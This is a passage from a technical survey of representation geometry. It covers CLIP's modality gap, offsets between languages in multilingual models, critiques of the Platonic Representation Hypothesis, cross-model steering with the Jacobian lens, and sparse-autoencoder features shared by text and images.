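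Training did not bring the cones together. When Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other, the contrastive loss rose. They also trained two models from scratch. In one, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, which cut the gap to 0.04, but training widened it again to 0.75. The starting position therefore explains only part of the final gap.

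The loss favoured a gap only at a low temperature, where small differences in similarity count heavily. Temperature is the reciprocal of the multiplier τ in the contrastive loss, and CLIP finishes training at a temperature of 0.01. Liang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small simulation only when some items lay closer to the wrong partner than to the right one.

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed the suspected causes together. They trained two image encoders on 2,048 photographs, giving both the same picture each time so that there was only one modality and no mismatched pairs. They also made the two sets of vectors overlap at the start. By the end of training, the loss was practically zero, which means the model matched the pictures with their copies. Yet a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two encoders' vectors apart had risen from 50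 to 100 per cent. Fahim and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss itself creates the gap, and they propose calling it a "contrastive gap". However, the averages of the two sets were only 0.06 apart, so the experiment does more to explain why the vectors separate than to explain the size of CLIP's gap.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, ran a similar test at 14 temperatures. Their two encoders started with identical weights and learned to match differently distorted copies of handwritten digits. The averages were 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.07 apart at 0.09. At higher temperatures, a classifier could no longer distinguish the encoders.

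Their explanation concerns mistakes that the model can't avoid. At a low temperature, the loss on a wrongly matched picture is roughly

L ≈ (similarity to the best wrong match − similarity to the right match) ÷ temperature

Suppose, using invented figures, that the two similarities are 0.50 and 0.45. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is 5. If training moves all the similarities towards their average, and these become 0.48 and 0.47, the loss falls to 1 although the match is still wrong. When the texts form a tight cluster some distance from a picture, its similarities to them are nearly equal, so a gap reduces the loss from unavoidable mistakes. This would also explain why the distance was so small in Fahim and colleagues' experiment, where few mistakes remained.

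Two recent theories give different causes for the gap. In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove that the gap is zero at the lowest possible loss, whether the encoders can place vectors anywhere or must keep each modality within a cone. They attribute the gap to dimension collapse, where each modality leaves some dimensions unused. If images and texts then occupy different subspaces, the gap can shrink only to the smallest angle those subspaces allow.

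Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) reply in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. In their simulations, a gap survived even when the vectors started with equal spread in every dimension. They argue that training begins with two tight clusters far apart and first removes the variation along the line between them. Once the model also matches items nearly one to one, training stops moving the clusters along that line, so it aligns the images and texts in every other direction but leaves the distance between the clusters in place.

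The two accounts are partly compatible, because Yi and colleagues describe the best possible result and Chowers and colleagues describe how training can stop short of it with almost no penalty. In the second account, training flattens each cluster in one direction, so it may cause some of the collapse. Both theories rely on idealised conditions, and neither shows how much each cause contributes in a model like CLIP.

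### What a constant offset changes

Researchers often simplify the gap between modalities. *COMET* (2026), a study of audio and text, cites work that treats the difference between an image and its caption as a constant offset plus random noise. The effect of the constant offset is easy to calculate.

Add the same vector c to every image vector. The difference between two images is (x₁ + c) − (x₂ + c) = x₁ − x₂, so all distances between images stay the same. A caption's score for an image changes from x·y to x·y + c·y. The lead of caption y₁ over caption y₂ therefore changes by

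c·(y₁ − y₂)

If c is perpendicular to the difference between the captions, this is zero and the ranking cannot change.

Suppose each vector has three numbers. The first represents "dog", the second represents "cat" and the third is unrelated to the content. The photograph of the dog is (0.6, 0.2, 0), the caption "dog" is (1, 0, 0.5) and the caption "cat" is (0, 1, 0.5).

| Vector added to every image | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" | Winner |
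|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | dog |
| (0, 0, 3) | 2.1 | 1.7 | dog |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.2 | cat |

The smaller shift makes the model choose the wrong caption, but the larger one does not. Rescaling the photograph's vector to length 1 afterwards would divide both of its scores by the same number, so the same caption would still score higher. Chowers and colleagues prove a general result for shifts in the captions. Each image keeps the same nearest caption if every caption moves by the same vector and that vector is at right angles to all the differences between captions. A large gap can therefore exist even when concepts are arranged in the same way.

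The offset does matter when one search covers both images and texts. In the example, adding (0, 0, 3) raises the score between any two photographs by 9 but the score between a photograph and either caption by only 1.5, so other photographs would rank above any caption. Role, Meyer and Amblard found this effect in *Fill the Gap* (2025) when they mixed 2,500 photographs with their 2,500 captions and searched the collection with each photograph. With CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, the right caption almost never appeared in the top 20.

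Role and colleagues then built new vectors from CLIP's similarities between images and texts, ignoring similarities within each modality. They did not use the true pairs. The right caption now appeared in the top 20 for 68 per cent of the photographs, so the information linking photographs to captions must already have been in CLIP's vectors.

### Closing the gap after training

Liang and colleagues changed the gap simply by moving CLIP's vectors. Accuracy on satellite photographs rose from 54.1 to 56.5 per cent with a smaller gap, but accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, rose from 90.1 to 90.8 per cent with a larger one. These differences are small and may partly result from choosing the distance that scored best on each test.

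Yi and colleagues compared three ways of changing a finished CLIP model. ImageNet, the harder test, has 1,000 classes.

| Change | Angle between averages, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7° | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Shift by the average difference | 7.0° | 81.0% | 60.4% |
| Remove the few dimensions that contribute most to the gap | 72.5° | 14.9% | 49.5% |
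| Keep only dimensions that images and texts both use | 5.4° | 86.4% | 62.5% |

The simple shift almost closed the gap on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. The worked example suggests this happened because the average difference probably pointed partly in a direction that distinguishes class names. Removing whole dimensions was far worse and hardly changed the angle, presumably because those dimensions also carried content.

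Chowers and colleagues avoided this problem by removing from the shift any part that lies along differences between captions. Closing the gap then left accuracy unchanged. It also made the model's choices more stable when noise was added to the vectors, and made the model more robust to reworded answers on questions about pictures. With the texts closer to the images, a small error in a text vector is less likely to move an image across the boundary between two captions.

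### Closing the gap during training

Training methods can also close the gap, but they change much else too. Mager and colleagues trained CLIP further on captioned photographs in several ways. One raised the temperature to 0.70. Another followed Fahim and colleagues in adding two kinds of terms to the loss, to pull true pairs together and spread the vectors out.

Their own method swaps the image and caption in some pairs in each batch. The model then sometimes has to distinguish a picture from other pictures as well as from texts, so moving all the pictures away from all the texts no longer reduces the loss.

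| Further training | Gap | Right caption ranked first | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| High temperature | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Extra terms in the loss | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Two of these models have the same gap of 0.12, but their ImageNet scores differ by more than 10 points. The model with the smallest gap is the worst at both tasks. A high temperature makes the loss less sensitive to the small differences in similarity that the model needs to tell similar classes apart.

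Fahim and colleagues had reported better results with the extra terms. The gap fell from 0.66 to 0.08, the right caption came first about as often as before, and average accuracy across five image datasets rose. But they replaced CLIP's final layer with a smaller, untrained one, and their model scored only 13 per cent on ImageNet with the ordinary loss. The extra terms may help a new layer learn but disrupt one that already works well.

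Different benchmarks also depend on different properties of the vectors. An offset that doesn't affect the choice of a caption for one photograph can still make a search through mixed material fail completely. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) cites a finding that closing the gap helps to match pictures with texts, while accuracy in classifying pictures depends more on how evenly the vectors spread out. But closing the gap doesn't reliably help with matching, which barely improved in the experiments of Fahim and Mager and their colleagues.

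### The same measurement between languages

The formula also measures the gap between two languages if English sentences replace the photographs and French sentences replace the captions. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020) examined mBERT and XLM-R, two models trained to fill in hidden words in about 100 languages. For each language, the researchers averaged the vectors of many sentences and subtracted that average from each sentence's vector. They then checked, on 3,000 sentences in six languages, how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language was its translation.

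| Treatment of the vectors | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 88.3% |
| Language average subtracted | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Linear map fitted to translations | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The languages evidently have offsets. Subtracting them corrects part of the mismatch, but a fitted map does much better. After the subtraction, a linear classifier could still identify a sentence's language from its mBERT representation, among 73 languages, 85 per cent of the time, down from 96 per cent. Either the languages differ in more than their averages or the estimated averages were imprecise.

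*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) also compared the directions in which each language's vectors vary, for 88 languages in XLM-R. The model's predictions became much worse when one language's vectors were projected onto another language's subspace. When that subspace was first shifted so that it was centered on the original language's average, the damage in the middle layers was only moderate. With the averages removed, the subspaces in layers 6 to 11 differed by about as much as a rotation of less than five degrees.

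Chang and colleagues point out that the languages' vectors essentially don't overlap before the subtraction. By that standard, XLM-R has a gap between languages as well, although it represents properties such as parts of speech along common directions. More than half of the 88 languages were Indo-European, so the average similarity may be higher than it would be for languages in general.

Newer models show the same pattern. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that accept images and text, using 4,146 picture descriptions in English and ten other languages. In Qwen3-VL-8B, descriptions of different pictures in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, and matching descriptions scored only 0.09 higher. Subtracting each language's average reduced the similarity of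 mismatched descriptions to almost zero and raised the margin to 0.69. In InternVL3.5-14B, the margin rose from 0.18 to 0.66. The same picture accompanied every translation, which may have made the matches stronger than they would be for text alone.

The offset also causes practical problems in multilingual search. *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) found that clustering sentence vectors tended to group them by language, and that removing a few directions from the vectors reduced this tendency. *SHIFT* (2026) still treats language bias as a problem in three multilingual search models and tests subtracting averages as one remedy.

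### A difference of kind or of degree

The gap between modalities and the gap between languages are both roughly constant offsets between sets of vectors that also share structure. Their sizes are harder to compare, because the language figures come from layers inside a single network, while CLIP's come from the outputs of two networks. A fair test would measure both offsets in one model that accepts images and several languages, then divide each offset by the typical spread of the vectors around the average of their own set.

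The causes of the two gaps differ more clearly. CLIP's gap arises between two encoders that share no weights and are trained with a loss that compares images only with texts. The offset between languages forms inside one network, where it helps determine which language the model writes in. When Zheng and colleagues shifted InternVL's activations towards the English average by only 0.3 per cent of their length, all the Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese answers switched to English. The answers still named about 54 per cent of the listed objects in the pictures. By contrast, Chowers and colleagues closed much of CLIP's gap without changing its accuracy.

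The two gaps also differ in how many retrieval errors remain after correction. With a linear map, XLM-R finds the right translation among 3,000 sentences almost every time. Fahim and colleagues nearly closed the gap between images and text in their version of CLIP, but the right caption still came first for only 26 per cent of photographs. The models and tests are not equivalent, and several captions may fit the same photograph. Still, the small remaining offset can't explain most of those failures, and incomplete captions are a likelier cause.

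### Two mistakes in reading the gap

Two modalities can share features even when there is a gap between them. Fahim and colleagues' two image encoders matched identical pictures, even though a classifier could perfectly separate the two encoders' vectors. Similarly, XLM-R's representations of different languages are separated but share common directions.

Removing a gap does not prove that features are shared. Given embeddings of photographs and of unrelated tax documents, subtracting each set's average would reduce the gap between them to zero, but the photographs would still have no meaningful matches among the documents. The high-temperature version of CLIP is a less extreme example, with almost no gap and much worse matching.

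A better test is to subtract each modality's average vector and then check whether each photograph lies closer to its own caption than to the others. Shuffled captions provide the baseline, and the averages should come from separate examples so that the test items don't influence the correction. Passing this test would show that the two sets of vectors correspond, but not which features are responsible or whether the model uses them in the same way for both modalities.

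## Compare models trained separately on text and on images

CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, so a match between the two in its vector space is weak evidence that images and text lead to similar representations on their own. A better test compares an image model trained without any text with a language model trained without any images. If the two models arrange concepts similarly, the most likely cause is the world that both the images and the text describe. The models' vector spaces have no common axes, so the models can't share features in the strict sense, and most comparisons test only whether they arrange concepts similarly.

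### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim of this kind. It proposes that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know objects only by the shadows they cast on a wall. The photograph of the sleeping dog and its caption would be two shadows of the same scene, and a model that learned from enough images or enough text would come to represent the scene itself.

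Huh and colleagues base their case partly on scale. If there is a best way to represent the data, a large network is more likely to be able to express something close to it, so two large networks should end up with similar representations, while two small ones would fall short in different ways. Training on many tasks should have a similar effect, because few representations will suit all of them. Several complicated solutions could still fit the data equally well, but Huh and colleagues argue that networks tend towards simple solutions, and that this tendency grows with size.

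These arguments apply to two image models as easily as to an image model and a language model. To connect the modalities, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world in which separate events follow one another and each modality records every event in its own way, without ever giving two events the same record. Some models learn which records tend to occur close together. For the best possible model of this kind, the similarity between records a and b is, up to a constant,

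log [ P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose dogs appear in 10 per cent of moments, sofas in 10 per cent, and both in 3 per cent. If dogs and sofas appeared independently, both would appear in 1 per cent of moments, so the ratio is 0.03/0.01 = 3, and its logarithm is about 1.1. The result is the same whether the model counts photographs or sentences, because each moment has exactly one photograph and one sentence. A model of photographs and a model of sentences would therefore learn the same similarities.

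Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions break the assumption that text and images carry the same information. They doubt, for example, that language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse. They expect that when two inputs carry different information, agreement between models will rise only to a limit set by the information the inputs share and the models' capacity. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

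Other critics accept that the models agree and object only to the conclusion about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the world's events, and the probabilities that govern them, are not representations, so representations can't converge on them. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), measures of similarity can't show what a representation is about. For example, two models might both group dogs with wolves, and the group could stand for canines or for furry animals with pointed ears.

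### Counting common neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured agreement with the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the average fraction of an item's k closest neighbours that two models have in common. It needs a set of pictures with captions. For each pair, the image model finds the k most similar pictures and the language model finds the k most similar captions:

score = average of (items on both lists ÷ k)

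If k is 3, and the photograph of the dog is closest to pictures 12, 40 and 77 while its caption is closest to captions 12, 58 and 90, this item scores 1/3 because the two lists share only item 12. Each model ranks only its own vectors, so the comparison doesn't require fitting a mapping between the two spaces.

On 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with k = 10, language models that predicted text better agreed more with image models. Better image models likewise agreed more with language models. CLIP's image encoder scored higher than encoders trained without captions, but lost some of this advantage after further training to classify pictures.

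The scores were low, however, reaching only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for a typical pair, the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. On average, the two models share only 1.35 of ten neighbours, but that is about fourteen times the 10 × 10/1,023 ≈ 0.1 expected from random lists. Huh and colleagues did not know whether 0.16 indicated strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

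The agreement depends on what the pictures show. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) fitted linear maps that predict one model's vectors from the other's and tested them on new pairs. The predictions were poor in the early layers and best in the middle and late ones. Turning the photographs grey did not reduce accuracy, but removing the objects from them reduced it considerably. Scrambling the words of the captions made the captions' vectors much harder to predict from the pictures. However, a fitted map can exploit any regular relationship between two sets of vectors, so the predictions can be good even if the two models place different items near each other.

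### Agreement that arises by chance

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can score higher without representing anything more similarly.

First, a model's width, the number of dimensions in its vectors, can inflate similarity scores. Many studies use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which mainly compares the largest patterns of variation in two sets of vectors. When vectors have many dimensions and there are few items, even unrelated sets appear to share patterns. The chance level of CKA grows roughly with the ratio of dimensions to items, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues re-examined.

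Deeper models also have more chances of getting a high score by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

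(observed score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. With invented figures, an observed score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30 would give 0.10/0.70 ≈ 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. Before the correction, CKA rose with the ability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with size. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, whose chance level doesn't depend on width, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive to short distances showed no agreement after correction. They conclude that models become more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations between things.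 Video and text gave the same pattern, provided the video encoder was large enough.

Comparisons between language models also show why raw CKA needs a baseline. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found an average CKA of 0.61 between trained models and 0.86 between models with random weights. High scores can evidently come from architecture, without any training.

### A larger collection of pictures

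Koepke and colleagues accept that the common neighbours are real but question how much they show. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1 per cent. If the collection has only a few dogs, both models may list the same ones because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the image model might find another grey dog curled up in the same position, while the language model finds a caption with nearly the same wording about a dog in a different position. The models would then disagree, even though both choices are reasonable.

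To test this, they kept the same 1,024 pictures and captions as starting points and searched for neighbours in ever larger collections, up to 15 million pairs from the web. These are the scores for DINOv2 and OpenLlama.

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Ten closest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Closest only | 0.058 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is almost zero in a collection this large. But most of the remaining matches that Koepke and colleagues inspected were near-copies of the original picture that their filter had missed. Stronger models and different image encoders did not prevent the fall. On a million Wikipedia pictures, captions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not stop them from falling.

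Any two models might disagree more on finer distinctions, so pairs of models from one modality are an essential control. Two sizes of OpenLlama gave the same closest neighbour for 59 to 62 per cent of captions, however large the collection. The figure for two sizes of DINOv2 was 35 to 45 per cent. These comparisons favour agreement, because each pair comes from one family with similar training. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which do not share a training recipe, agreed less, but their score was also much more stable than the scores between images and text.

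When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection, the agreement between images and text also stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of 15 million, each list contains 150,000 neighbours. The two models then agree on something like "indoor scenes with animals", and perhaps on "dogs", but not on which dogs are most like a given dog.

The two critiques disagree about how fine the surviving agreement is. Gröger and colleagues describe it as local, in contrast to the global agreement that disappeared after correction. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is already a coarse measure, so the agreement is only about broad categories. Shuffling captions can't settle this, because it only tests whether agreement exceeds chance. Koepke and colleagues varied the fineness directly, so their evidence is stronger on this point.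 But their results also support part of what Gröger and colleagues found. Among a million pictures, better language models again agreed more with DINOv2 when the neighbour lists covered 1 per cent of the collection, though not when they had only ten entries.

Sound and video show the same pattern as photographs. Koepke and colleagues compared a language model, Gemma 2 9B, with a video encoder on 100,000 clips and with an audio encoder on 100,000 recordings. Agreement fell as the collections grew when they used a fixed number of neighbours, but held steady when they set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection. Better language models had slightly higher agreement with the video encoder but not with the audio encoder, perhaps because the captions for sounds were very short. These tests used fewer models and smaller collections than the photograph tests.

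### Whether better language models still agree more

The hypothesis predicts that agreement will keep rising as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with the original 1,024 pictures and 55 language models, 19 from the earlier study and 36 newer ones. They used the 19 older models to fit a line relating a model's ability to its agreement with DINOv2, then extended the line to the newer models.

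On tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, agreement had levelled off, and the old trend line predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than guessing their average. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued, but it disappeared when the researchers replaced the neighbour score with corrected global measures. Further training to follow instructions or reason at length doesn't explain the result, because newer models without such training also failed to follow the line.

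This is good evidence against a simple extrapolation from 2024, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit. The newest language models in the comparison date from 2025, but all four image encoders were versions of DINOv2, from 2023. An old image encoder could limit the score however good the language model becomes. Koepke and colleagues leave improving both kinds of model together to future work.

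### Several captions and longer captions

One photograph can have many correct captions, and this alone can reduce the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Koepke and colleagues took real photographs with 11 generated captions each and added the captions to the collection one at a time. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.110 to 0.008. When they instead added up to 12 generated pictures for each text, the score fell from 0.119 to 0.012.

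The drop here is an artifact of the measure, because a caption's closest neighbours are now mostly other captions of the same photograph, while the photograph has no copies and its neighbours are photographs of different scenes. Two measures that compare all the distances in the collection hardly changed. He and colleagues found that several captions can help. When they averaged the vectors of up to 15 captions of one photograph, the average was easier to predict from the photograph than the vector of a single caption, with little further gain after about ten. Averaging probably cancels out incidental differences in wording, and it did not help when they shuffled the photograph-caption pairs.

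Short captions are a more serious explanation for poor agreement, since a language model can't represent a lamp in a photograph if the caption doesn't mention it. Huh and colleagues had already found that more detailed captions improved agreement. Koepke and colleagues extended the test by having Google's Gemini describe the same photographs at lengths from one sentence to more than 1,000 words. Agreement rose with length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

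They judged that level against the same-modality ceiling, which is how strongly two good models of the same modality agree. Besides CKA, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks the distances between all pairs of items in each model and correlates the two rankings. CKA can be high when both models separate animals from vehicles. RSA counts every pair equally, so it also depends on whether the models agree on finer comparisons, such as whether a particular dog is closer to a particular cat or a particular wolf. The photographs came from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

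| Measure | Agreement between images and text, as a share of the ceiling for image models |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA, only photographs of the same class | 77–85% |

Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share a coarse layout but organise the details differently. Longer captions did not bring the scores much closer to the ceiling, as they should have if captions merely omitted details. In another analysis that supports this conclusion, the RSA score for DINOv2 and OpenLlama was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions along which each model's vectors vary most, and 0.55 when they kept all directions. For two image models, including all directions made almost no difference to the score, so the additional directions contain more than noise.

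The last row of the table fits this conclusion less well. Differences between photographs of one class are among the finest, yet the models agree on them better, relative to the ceiling, than on the full ranking. Almost all pairs in the full ranking come from different classes, so much of the disagreement may be about how individual pictures relate across classes, such as whether a dog on a sofa is more like a cat on a sofa or a wolf in snow. It makes sense for an image model to give weight to the sofa, whereas a language model may give more weight to the animal.

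The model that wrote the descriptions might also have left out the same details at every length. Even so, these results suggest that short captions don't explain all of the disagreement.

### From similar arrangement to similar effects

Models can represent problems in similar ways and still use those representations differently. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one language model's activations whether the model's answer would be correct, then applied it to other models. It was right 66 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 63 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions it relied on changed at most 5.5 per cent of answers, so the information was present in several models but had little effect on what they did.

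Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, therefore compared the effects of directions. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that other researchers had applied to Claude. For each word, it finds the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers measure how small changes at that layer alter the vectors in the final layer and average the result over many passages. This gives a matrix J. If u is the vector with which the model scores the word "dog" at the end, the direction for "dog" at the earlier layer is

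v = Jᵀu

Murphy and Brostow computed such directions in two models and looked for a rotation that carries one set onto the other. A rotation can fit well only if the two sets already have a similar arrangement. Suppose, in two dimensions, that "dog" and "cat" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in model A, and (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) in model B. A quarter turn carries both words from A to B. If "elephant" is (0, 1) in A, the same turn predicts (−1, 0) in B, although it was not fitted on elephants. Adding that vector to B's activations should then make B more likely to mention an elephant. (These figures are invented.)

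A rotation fitted on 6,000 words between language models of different families also worked well for words outside that set. Steering a model towards "dog" also makes related words such as "puppy" more likely. The rotated directions reproduced these side effects 92 per cent as well as the best linear map, which can stretch the space in addition to rotating it.

#### Changing what a model reports in half a picture

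Murphy and Brostow next took directions from four language models, three of them trained only on text, and rotated them into the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B. In one example, they placed two photographs of dogs side by side and added the rotated difference between "elephant" and "dog" to the patches in the left half. When asked about each half, the model identified an elephant on the left and a dog on the right.

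Across 24 pairs of objects, the model named the new object only in the edited half in 92 per cent of tests. With a real photograph of the new object, it did so in 90 per cent, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words had no effect. The edit also changed the model's answers about attributes, such as whether the object had wheels. Where the old and new objects called for different answers, 74 per cent of the model's answers matched those for a real picture of the new object, compared with 6 per cent without the edit.

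The match is striking, but it may come from Qwen3-VL's training on pictures paired with text. The directions in its image encoder are also defined by their effect on the words the model produces, so the comparison is between two sets of word effects and leaves out whatever else the encoder represents. When the researchers applied the same kind of edit to unrelated or blank pictures, the model still named the new object 26 to 38 per cent of the time, so some of the effect evidently doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

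#### Image models that never learned from text

Murphy and Brostow ran a harder test on 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes and had never processed a word. They fitted rotations on nearly 600 class names and tested them on 120 others. Adding a language model's rotated direction to every image patch multiplied the odds of the intended class, relative to the other classes, by about 20. The average effect was positive in all 437 combinations of a classifier and a language model.

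On a logarithmic scale, the rotated direction produced an increase of 3.1, which is 23 per cent of the 13.5 produced by the classifier's own direction. For transfer from classifiers to language models, the figure was 20 per cent. With the best linear map, the figures were only 27 and 23 per cent, so most of the shortfall doesn't come from restricting the map to a rotation.

The effect was also imprecise. About two-thirds of the increase extended to related classes, so a direction for one breed of dog might promote dogs in general. The intended class rose more than all its close relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent by chance. Using a different method, Koepke and colleagues similarly found that the models agree better on the kind of thing than on the particular thing. Language also influenced these classifiers somewhat, because people chose the 1,000 classes and each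 class has a name.

Results for image encoders trained without labels were worse. Murphy and Brostow added a simple linear classifier to versions of DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3, and compared the resulting directions with those of language models. The mutual nearest-neighbour score, corrected for chance, was 0.140, compared with 0.174 when they gave the encoders' layers random weights, so training had contributed nothing to the match. The same encoders' ordinary activations scored 0.215. The DINOv2 results are therefore evidence that training on images alone can produce an arrangement of concepts similar to that in language models, but not that the directions have similar effects. In CLIP and similar models, the agreement in effects came from the text encoder.

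Murphy and Brostow conclude that the method seems to require a model trained all the way through to produce words or categories. But V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained without labels, agreed well with ordinary video classifiers when Murphy and Brostow read it through a more elaborate classifier with four attention layers. The simple classifier may therefore have been part of the problem with DINOv2. The V-JEPA 2 comparison was between video models, so it doesn't show agreement with language models.

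### The comparison with languages

Koepke and colleagues measured the same-modality ceiling for text by giving two language models the same English captions, so it doesn't measure agreement across languages. An English caption and its French translation differ in wording, grammar and sometimes content, so two models given one each would probably agree less.

Other evidence is indirect. Huh and colleagues cite research in which an encoder trained on one language, such as English, worked with a decoder trained on another, such as French. This was possible once both models represented each input by its similarities to the same set of examples. Yin and colleagues matched English sentences with Chinese ones more precisely than photographs with captions, but the tests were not directly comparable.

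A direct comparison would need one model trained only on English, another only on French, and an image encoder trained without text. The English model would read captions, the French model their translations, and the image encoder the photographs. Researchers could then compute the mutual nearest-neighbour score for each pair of models as the collection grows. If the English-French score held steady while both scores involving images fell sharply, separately trained models of two languages would share fine structure that image and text models do not. If all three scores fell sharply, much of the disagreement would come from training the models separately.

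Comparing separately trained models can answer only part of the question, even if the result is clear. The main findings about shared features across languages come from single networks trained on several languages together, which encourages reuse of features in a way that training two separate networks does not. Low agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLlama is therefore evidence against the idea that all sufficiently good models arrive at the same representation, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a single model trained on both images and text shares features between them. In such a model, researchers can check directly whether one feature responds to both.

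## Extract features that respond to both text and images

In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some neurons in CLIP's image encoder responded both to a thing and to its written name. Both inputs were images, since the encoder received the name as a picture of the word. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to both photographs and typed text. These findings show that one feature can respond to text and images, but not how common such features are.

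To identify features that respond to both text and images, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on both kinds of input and score every feature it learns. The results depend heavily on the SAE's design. On the same models, some designs produce features that are almost all specific to one modality, while others produce mostly shared features.

### Score every feature in one dictionary

The usual procedure begins with activations from similar numbers of photographs and captions. Researchers mix them, train a single SAE on the mixture, and then record how strongly each feature responds to each modality. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, define a feature's modality score as

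score = average strength on images ÷ (average strength on images + average strength on text)

A feature that is active only on images scores 1, one active only on text scores 0, and one equally active on both scores 0.5. If a dog feature has an average strength of 0.03 on photographs and 0.02 on captions, it scores 0.6.

This score, like the evenness score Harrasse and colleagues used for languages, doesn't measure what a feature responds to. A feature active on photographs of dogs and on captions about buses could also score 0.5. A shared feature should therefore also be active on both a photograph and its own caption more often than on both a photograph and a random caption.

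### The modality split

Papadimitriou and colleagues applied this procedure to CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2, and AIMv2, which learned by predicting its input piece by piece. They used 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Each embedding is a single vector for a whole photograph or caption.

In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1. Some features scored near 0.5, but most of these were weak. When the researchers weighted each feature by its average strength, almost all the weight fell on features used for a single modality. This is the modality split, in which one concept activates different SAE features for images and for text.

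A single SAE might have produced the split by accident, so the researchers trained five on SigLIP 2 with different random starting weights. The average similarity between matched features was only 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but 0.92 among the 512 strongest, which accounted for about 99 per cent of the total strength. Changing the mixture of images and text from 5:1 to 1:5 altered how many features the SAE learned for each modality but left the strongest ones much the same. The split among strong features is therefore reproducible, but a claim about a rare feature, such as one for yaks, needs checking with several SAEs.

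The directions of these features were less specific to one modality than their activity was. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction as a simple classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. Many directions did little better than guessing, even though their features activated for only one modality.

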